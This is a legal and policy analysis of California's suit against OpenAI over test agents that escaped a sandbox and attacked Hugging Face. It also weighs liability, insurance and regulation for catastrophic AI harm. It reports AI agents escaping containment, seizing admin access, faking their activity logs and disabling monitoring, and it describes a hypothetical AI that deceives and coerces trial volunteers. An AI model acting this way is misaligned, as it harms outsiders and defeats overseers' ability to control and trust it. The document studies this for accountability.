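At a press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI is unlikely to argue, as Air Canada seemed to, that its software is responsible for its own actions. It could argue that it had no reason to expect an attack like this one, though the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

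### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 of these, according to the state. In its press release, California calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". But as Rijo points out, the complaint counts loss-of-control events and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The total could therefore include minor escapes that harmed nobody.

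Others were serious. The complaint mentions foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also describes an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems.

A company has no general duty to publish every failed experiment, so the more than 50 incidents that OpenAI left unreported do not prove that it deceived anyone. The omission would matter more if OpenAI had let people believe that 27 was the full number, or if the unreported incidents were as bad as the reported ones. Bonta's office could not tell whether either was true, because it had not received the details.

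The office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The state alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply", handing over only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the office and will continue to share information. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Instead, he sued less than seven weeks after serving it, which gave him the ordinary tools of a lawsuit, including questioning OpenAI's employees under oath.

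### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as well as misleading advertising. The three adjectives are separate grounds, so the state needs to prove only one.

Under the *unlawful* branch, a court can treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. Hacking laws are the obvious candidates. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely be a criminal violation of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law's main offences require intentional access without permission, and California's computer crime statute requires someone to have acted knowingly. OpenAI had told its agents to hack inside a test, so both statutes are hard to apply unless the state can show that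 someone at the company knew where the agents were going and let them continue. Creating a public nuisance is also an offence in California, so if the state's second claim succeeds, it could supply the unlawful act for the first.

California's courts have never settled on one test for the *unfair* branch in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others ask whether it offends a policy written into a statute. Still others apply the FTC's unfairness test, under which one question is whether the injured party could reasonably have avoided the harm. Hugging Face could not have avoided it, because it did not know that OpenAI was testing the agents.

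OpenAI can argue that tests of hacking ability protect the public by revealing dangers before a model's release, and that they are worthless with the safety filters on. This justifies running the test without filters, but not using a flawed sandbox. OpenAI could have measured the same ability with stronger isolation and closer monitoring, though these would have cost money and perhaps slowed the work. A court that weighs harm against usefulness should therefore ask how much anyone benefited from the weaker precautions.

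The *fraudulent* branch, like the FTC's test for deception, requires only that OpenAI was likely to mislead people, not that it committed fraud in the ordinary sense. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI has more room to dispute whether its monitoring was robust than whether it was continuous, because its logs could show whether any person or system was watching the agents at a given hour.

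### An unreleased model and a victim that was not a customer

In August a coalition of attorneys general had already told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). The agents had escaped from a research environment, and at least one of the models was not on sale. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, however, one member of the coalition described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, which makes the case sound more like an ordinary one about a dangerous product.

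This matters less in California than in Iowa, as does the fact that Hugging Face was not acting as a customer, because California's law covers any "business act or practice". Courts have applied it to companies that harmed their competitors, and would probably accept that testing models is part of OpenAI's business. An attorney general also does not have to show that anyone lost money. The law can apply to harm outside the state if the conduct took place in California, where OpenAI is based.

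The claim would still stretch consumer law. The FTC has for years sued companies whose careless security let hackers steal customers' data, but unlike those customers, the organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked had entrusted nothing to its test environment. Their losses look more like grounds for a negligence suit, which they could bring themselves. A judge could accept California's broad reading of "business practice" and still doubt that lawmakers meant it to cover accidents during testing.

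The deception theory faces a different difficulty, because it depends on who received OpenAI's assurances. The complaint says these assurances misled both customers and the public. Rijo cites the complaint's figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, but very few of them will have read the Preparedness Framework.

The leading California precedent on such statements is Kasky v. Nike (2002). Nike had defended the treatment of workers in its overseas factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. The state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these were commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential buyers to protect its sales. The government may regulate commercial speech if it is misleading. The federal Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without ruling, and the parties settled. Kasky suggests that a company's account of how it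 makes its products can be commercial speech even if it never appears in an advertisement. OpenAI could answer that a paper on AI risk, written for researchers and officials, is part of a public debate and not a sales pitch.

The state would also have a stronger case if it found customers who cared about containment. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday may not care how OpenAI isolates its tests, but a business that gives an OpenAI agent access to its email and servers has a strong reason to care whether the company can keep agents within their limits. If OpenAI's sales staff gave such customers the same assurances about containment, the case would look much more like ordinary consumer deception.

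### California's frontier AI law

California's law for the most capable models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Bonta did not bring a separate claim under it, and the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. A violation of SB 53 could still serve as the unlawful act under the first claim.

SB 53 applies to developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the company may not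 make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with the framework. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the governor's emergency services office within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

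The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without an injury, if the deception reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk.

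KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the last category is narrower, covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the investigators found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. California could therefore argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, although it would have to explain why its own emergency office had concluded otherwise.

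SB 53's ban on misleading statements may fit better. OpenAI would have violated it if its claims about monitoring misrepresented how it manages catastrophic risk. A single violation can carry the same penalty as 400 under the Unfair Competition Law, so it is puzzling that Bonta did not sue under SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state would also have to connect the testing to catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. The Unfair Competition Law has neither limit, and Bonta can ask to add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's records support one.

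SB 53 might even help OpenAI. In Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that another law clearly permits. OpenAI could point out that lawmakers considered loss of control and chose to require reports of only the worst cases. But the court also distinguished permitting something from failing to prohibit it, and an exemption from reporting an escape does not permit a company to let its agents attack another company.

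Many critics had called the law weak before the attack. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warned that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is roughly what happened, since most of the public details came from OpenAI and investigators it had chosen to let in.

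Even when companies report, the public may learn little. The reporting section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack, requires the emergency office to omit from its reports to the legislature and the governor any trade secrets and anything that could compromise a developer's cybersecurity. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a critical first step but argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

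Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that within weeks a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the existing law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. That allegation would be much easier to prove than a claim about what caused the July attack, because it concerns missing documents.

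### Whether a risk of future attacks is a nuisance

The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on customers. In California, a public nuisance must harm health or interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, and be substantial and unreasonable.

A single break-in mainly wrongs the company whose systems were attacked, so Bonta treats OpenAI's testing as a continuing danger to everyone. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that the practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The complaint extends that risk to "any computer or network connected to the internet".

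Courts have sometimes refused to treat fear of an accident as a nuisance. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared that fuel tanks near an airport might explode. People v. ConAgra (2017) is more helpful to Bonta. An appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes, whether or not a child in each home had already been poisoned. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous.

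OpenAI's agents have already attacked several organisations, so California does not have to rely on fear alone. Causation is also simpler than it was for the paint makers, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, whereas the paint had been on other people's walls for decades.

The state must still show that the danger continues. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. But in early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that problem persists, the state can argue that the new safeguards have not removed the danger.

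A broad ruling for California could apply to much more than AI testing, because any company that sells software with security flaws also creates a risk for computers connected to the internet. A court could avoid this by finding a nuisance only when a developer runs agents capable of attacking others, knows that they may ignore their instructions, and does not adequately contain them. This narrower rule fits the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and deliberately removed protections for the tests.

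If Bonta wins, the judge can order OpenAI to *abate* the nuisance, which means removing the danger. The order would address future risk, not compensate Hugging Face. It might require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better, have staff watch high-risk tests as they run, or let an outside inspector check the sandbox. OpenAI would probably object that judges are not equipped to design AI experiments. California could reply by asking for the monitoring described in OpenAI's own framework, so that the judge would not have to invent a standard.

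An order to stop testing until OpenAI can guarantee that no agent will escape would be much harder to defend, because OpenAI might never be able to guarantee that. Boone reports that the company's own research, published in November, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Without tests, OpenAI would also know less about what its models can do. A short halt while it repairs a known flaw is more realistic. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire.

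### From $400,000 to $25 billion

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and California seeks that amount from each of the two defendants. The statute does not define a violation, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as one.

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
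| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| User misled about safety (assumed number) | 5 million | $25 billion |

California courts count violations in a way that fits the case, considering the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the company repeated the conduct. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made false claims, regardless of how many they made to that person.

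Violations are harder to count when a company publishes a statement to everyone. In the case over Overstock's misleading price comparisons, the courts counted days, and the retailer owed $6.8 million. The courts were stricter with Johnson & Johnson, which owed about $302 million in 2022 for misrepresenting the risks of pelvic mesh implants. They counted the deceptive documents it had circulated, at $1,250 each. The total excludes penalties for sales conversations, which the appeals court removed because the state had not proved what the sales staff told doctors.

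California would face the same problem of proof. Five million people is only about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, but the state would need evidence that this many people received a misleading assurance about testing. The number of ChatGPT account holders would not be enough, though records of how many people opened a page containing the assurance would help.

The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the violations were, whether they were wilful, and what the defendant can pay. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. A penalty near $25 billion is therefore very unlikely, even if the judge counts violations by the number of users.

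The smallest figure is also uncertain, because an incident is not necessarily a violation. If the case is about deception, the violation is the misleading statement, and if it is about unfair testing, a badly run test might count once, however many agents took part. The figures also depend on both defendants being liable. The complaint does not separate their conduct, and the Foundation could argue that overseeing safety is different from running the tests. If that argument succeeded, every total in the table would fall by half.

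The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices. Since 2024, a California law has let the attorney general seek such profits even when no particular victim can get them back. But an unreleased model earns nothing, so the state would have to estimate what OpenAI saved by skipping safeguards or connect the tests to income from a model OpenAI later sold. If the judge counts violations narrowly, the order to change OpenAI's testing would matter far more than the money.

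### OpenAI's response and the suit against its competitors

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

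The fact that other developers have the same problem is not a defence in itself, and it may help the state. If the whole industry knew that agents might ignore their limits, OpenAI would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. It would have a stronger argument if it could show that its precautions were at least as good as those of other developers, because a court could consider that when deciding whether its testing was unreasonable.

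Four advocacy groups are already suing several of those developers under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's suit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. In one of its examples, an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false report, and in another, Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

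The groups make a much broader argument than Bonta. They say that no developer has a reliable way to control its systems, and that the defendants "must be stopped". In California's complaint, Bonta accepts that AI could bring great benefits if companies develop it safely, and challenges one company's safeguards. A judge could grant much of what he wants without deciding whether anyone should build such models.

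As private plaintiffs, the groups cannot collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a medical association could meet this requirement with the time its staff had spent countering an insurer's policy. The AI groups may be able to do the same, but they will have to show that they spent resources responding to a specific practice and not just on their general work on AI.

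A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first formal response to Bonta is not due before mid-December. OpenAI may begin with a *demurrer*, California's equivalent of the motion to dismiss in Garcia. The judge would then have to decide whether an internal test can be an unfair business practice, and whether the risk of another escape can be a nuisance, before any trial over what OpenAI knew.

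## What these laws can and cannot do about catastrophic harm

OpenAI could pay for the damage its agents did at Hugging Face, but no developer could pay for an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, or a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid. Harm on that scale weakens every kind of lawsuit, because the most a company can lose is far less than the damage it might do.

### When liability works better than rules made in advance

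*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), sets out the standard comparison between liability, which makes people pay after they cause harm, and regulation, which tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell identified four considerations: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct rules.

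Liability has an advantage when the people who create a risk understand it best, because they can choose precautions that fit their own situation. Frontier developers know more about their models than any court or agency, but they may still know too little. OpenAI, for example, learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. A company that underestimates a risk takes even less care under liability, according to a companion paper (Shavell, 1983, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*). A regulator could correct for that only if it had better information than the company.

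The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when victims cannot trace the harm to its source or when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Investigators might never discover which model helped a terrorist, and someone who stole a model would try to hide where it came from.

A regulator has to be paid every year, while courts act only after harm occurs. This is a weak reason to prefer liability, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise. A regulator costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

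The remaining consideration, ability to pay, is the most serious problem for frontier models.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.2 percent risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and better safeguards would cut that risk to 0.1 percent. On average the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of harm a year (0.1 percent of $10 trillion), so they are worth that much to society. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so to them the safeguards are worth only $0.5 billion a year (0.1 percent of $500 billion). If the safeguards cost $2 billion a year, a company that cared only about profit would not buy them.

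Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. In Shavell's model, the company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the company's assets. If the chance of a suit were only 50%, the safeguards would be worth $0.25 billion to the company.

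*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that the problem also affects whether the company takes the risk at all. Without safeguards, the expected harm in this example is $20 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. A project that earned the company $5 billion a year would be profitable, but society would lose unless other people gained at least $15 billion a year from it.

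Even $0.5 billion may overstate how much liability adds to the owners' incentive to be careful. A disaster that large would probably ruin the company without any lawsuit, so they already have that much reason to prevent it. But the people who run AI companies would also live through the disaster, and they may care about more than profit.

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the safeguards as reasonable care, adopting them would remove the company's whole expected loss of $1 billion. That is twice the incentive under strict liability, but still a tenth of the safeguards' value to society.

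Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly for this reason. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show the consequences under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's cost plus expected liability | Society's cost plus expected harm |
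|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the company would choose the basic programme. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would choose that one, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing. It would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, whatever the court required, because doing nothing costs it $100 million on average. These figures do not support Ramakrishnan's expectation that negligence law would give the company a significant incentive to adopt that programme too.

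### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts can solve the problem by charging companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Weil was answering an article in Lawfare, written by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, which argued that regulation should come first and tort law second. (Tort law is the law under which injured people sue for damages, including negligence and product liability.)

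Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk amounts to $2 billion of expected harm, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

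American law makes such an award difficult. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. Here the ratio is 200 to 1, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards with a ratio above nine to one will be constitutional. The Court upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone at risk from the catastrophe Weil describes would be outside the lawsuit. Weil suggests that legislatures could change the rules, but they cannot override the Constitution, so they might do better to create a civil penalty for the same risk.

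The jury would also have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure. The award should be $200 million if the chance of catastrophe were 0.02 percent, and $20 billion if it were 2 percent. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and that a jury does so after seeing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a jury has to choose a number even if it is unsure, whereas a regulator can order more tests.

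The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If only one risky deployment in ten led to a lawsuit before a catastrophe, the award would have to be $20 billion for companies to expect to pay an average of $2 billion per risky deployment. An award that size could bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that liability works poorly for dangers that give no warning.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophic harm. In a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded this and proposed basing damages largely on how closely the failure is connected to that risk. A developer would then pay more for a deception that could recur on a larger scale than for an ordinary error.

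Ramakrishnan raises a different concern, that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. A test that reveals a risk can later help a claimant prove that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Under Weil's scheme, a developer's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe could become the basis for the award. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, argues that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability, and cites nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. But regulators require many of the records that nuclear plants and airlines keep, so those industries are weak evidence of what developers would do under liability alone.

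Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk in advance, without waiting for a near miss. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, explains that the law has to require such insurance because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. It cites evidence that similar requirements have improved outcomes for environmental risks. In the $10 trillion example, a fair premium for full cover would be $20 billion a year. The safeguards would halve the premium, saving the company $10 billion a year, which is their full value to society.

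But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, so policies would cover only a fraction of the harm. Shavell also warned that insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions it takes. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier developers share any liability that one of them could not pay. Five companies worth $500 billion each could together cover $2.5 trillion, and each would have a reason to monitor the others.

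### Three disasters under three bodies of law

The existing laws differ in who can use them and when. The table applies them to three disasters: an attack with a weapon that a model helped someone make, an escape by test agents, and the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Disaster | UDAP law | Product liability and negligence | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
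| Help with a weapon | The FTC or an attorney general, before or after an attack, over false safety claims or an unfair release; injunction, penalties | Injured people and families, after an attack, over missing safeguards; damages | Usually nobody |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | An attorney general, usually after an escape, over false safety claims or careless testing; injunction, penalties | Victims, after the harm, mostly for negligent testing; damages | The authority, if agents took personal data and the GDPR applies; order to stop, fine |
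| Stolen weights | The FTC or an attorney general, over false security claims or weak security; injunction, penalties | Victims of a later attack, for negligent security; damages | The authority, if the weights contain personal data; orders, fine |

If a company's language model helped someone with a weapon, the families of people killed with that weapon would have the same difficulty proving causation as the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting. Even if the families won, the company might be unable to pay.

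A consumer protection agency could act before an attack. If a developer advertised that its model refused to help with biological weapons, the agency could test the claim and sue if the refusals were easy to get around, though the suit might change only the advertising. An unfairness claim could go further, because it covers practices *likely* to cause substantial injury. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a website that printed cheques without checking who owned the accounts, which let fraudsters take money from strangers. The operator had known about the fraud. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr partly because it had never alleged that Rytr had such knowledge, so a developer that ignored warnings about weapons would be more exposed to an unfairness claim than one that received none.

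Data protection law would be almost useless here, because instructions for making a toxin are not personal data.

*Loss of control inside a laboratory.* Product liability law is poorly suited to a model that nobody has sold or released, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use as one of the law's limits. The EU's new directive likewise exempts products that the maker never put on the market. Negligence law would still apply, but victims would struggle to find out what went wrong, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

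Ramakrishnan proposes two changes for such cases. Developers would owe compensation for financial harm when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. A jury could also infer negligence from the behaviour itself, without evidence of a particular mistake. These changes would help an organisation whose systems an agent had broken into, but the developer could still pay only from its own assets.

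California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can ask for a court order to change how a company tests its models. The suit came four months after the attack. A state usually learns about poor containment only after something has escaped, unless an employee reports the problem earlier. If agents copied health records from a European hospital, a data protection authority might fine the developer and order it to delete the records. But the GDPR would cover a test run in California only if the test had a sufficient connection to the EU.

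Someone who steals a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run the copy anywhere. No court order can bring the copy back, so suing the developer after the theft can only protect its other models. Victims of a later attack could claim that the developer had guarded the weights carelessly, but they would first have to show that the attacker used the stolen model.

A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC can treat weak data security as an unfair practice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order telling a laboratory to keep its data reasonably secure, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to secure a model's weights would therefore have to list specific measures, which the FTC would have to work out.

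If someone steals a model's weights, the company's duties under the GDPR could depend on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, the company may have to report the theft as a data breach. Otherwise, the GDPR does not cover the theft, however dangerous the model is. Weil accepts that developers may be unable to stop a foreign state's hackers and may need both rules and direct help from the government.

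### Whether companies will promise less

Deception law depends on what a company says, so a company can reduce its legal risk by saying less. Anthropic is a useful test case because it dropped one of the industry's best-known safety promises.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without that commitment (Anthropic 2026). Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety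 restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

If Anthropic had quietly passed one of its thresholds while the old policy was still on its website, a state attorney general might have had a good deception claim. The state would have had to show that the pledge mattered to customers, which is more plausible for businesses that chose Anthropic for its caution than for people who used its models for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Once Anthropic had openly withdrawn the pledge, the state could no longer bring that claim over anything the company did afterwards, because a company that changes its policy publicly does not deceive people unless it never meant to keep the original promise.

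Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be relied on.

The episode is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits makes companies promise less, since Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pledge. The company also still makes public statements about safety, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. A state could sue over a false risk report just as it could over a false advertisement. But Anthropic can accurately report that its safeguards are inadequate and keep training, which the old pledge would have ruled out.

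Unfairness law partly solves this problem, because a state can use it even against a company that releases a dangerous model without promising anything. Negligence law doesn't require a promise either, and a jury may think worse of a developer that had no safety policy at all. But without a broken promise to serve as the standard, the state or the victim must prove what a reasonable developer would have done.

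Mandatory disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach. However, a company that writes its own framework can still write a weaker one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead and to require independent audits.

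### What rules made in advance would add

The EU's AI Act already requires more than publication. Its duties for general-purpose models, those able to perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document these models and give information to businesses that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

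These duties apply even if there is no victim, false statement or successful attack. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. This is clearly a better way to deal with stolen weights than asking whether they contain personal data. The Act is weaker on accidents inside a laboratory, because it generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market.

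In the United States, three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the company used them internally or released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.
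- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gaps in the existing laws. Testing before internal use might have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox before its agents escaped, and the liability rule would cover organisations that never bought anything from the developer. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people overseeing the work. These requirements would resemble Anthropic's old pledge, but they would also bind its competitors, and no company could withdraw from them.

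Weil objects to such laws because no regulator can write rules that guarantee safety when nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe. Weil adds that rules tend to enforce established practices, while strict liability rewards a company for finding better ones. But a regulator can require tests, and stop a release when the results are bad, without knowing how to build a safe model. Shavell worried that a single regulatory standard would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others, but there are so few developers that evaluators could examine each one separately.

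In Shavell's model, combining rules with liability is usually best, because rules set a minimum and liability gives companies a reason to do more. If a company can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability may add nothing to the rules. Lawsuits can therefore do much more about a death or a contained cyberattack than about a $10 trillion disaster.

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
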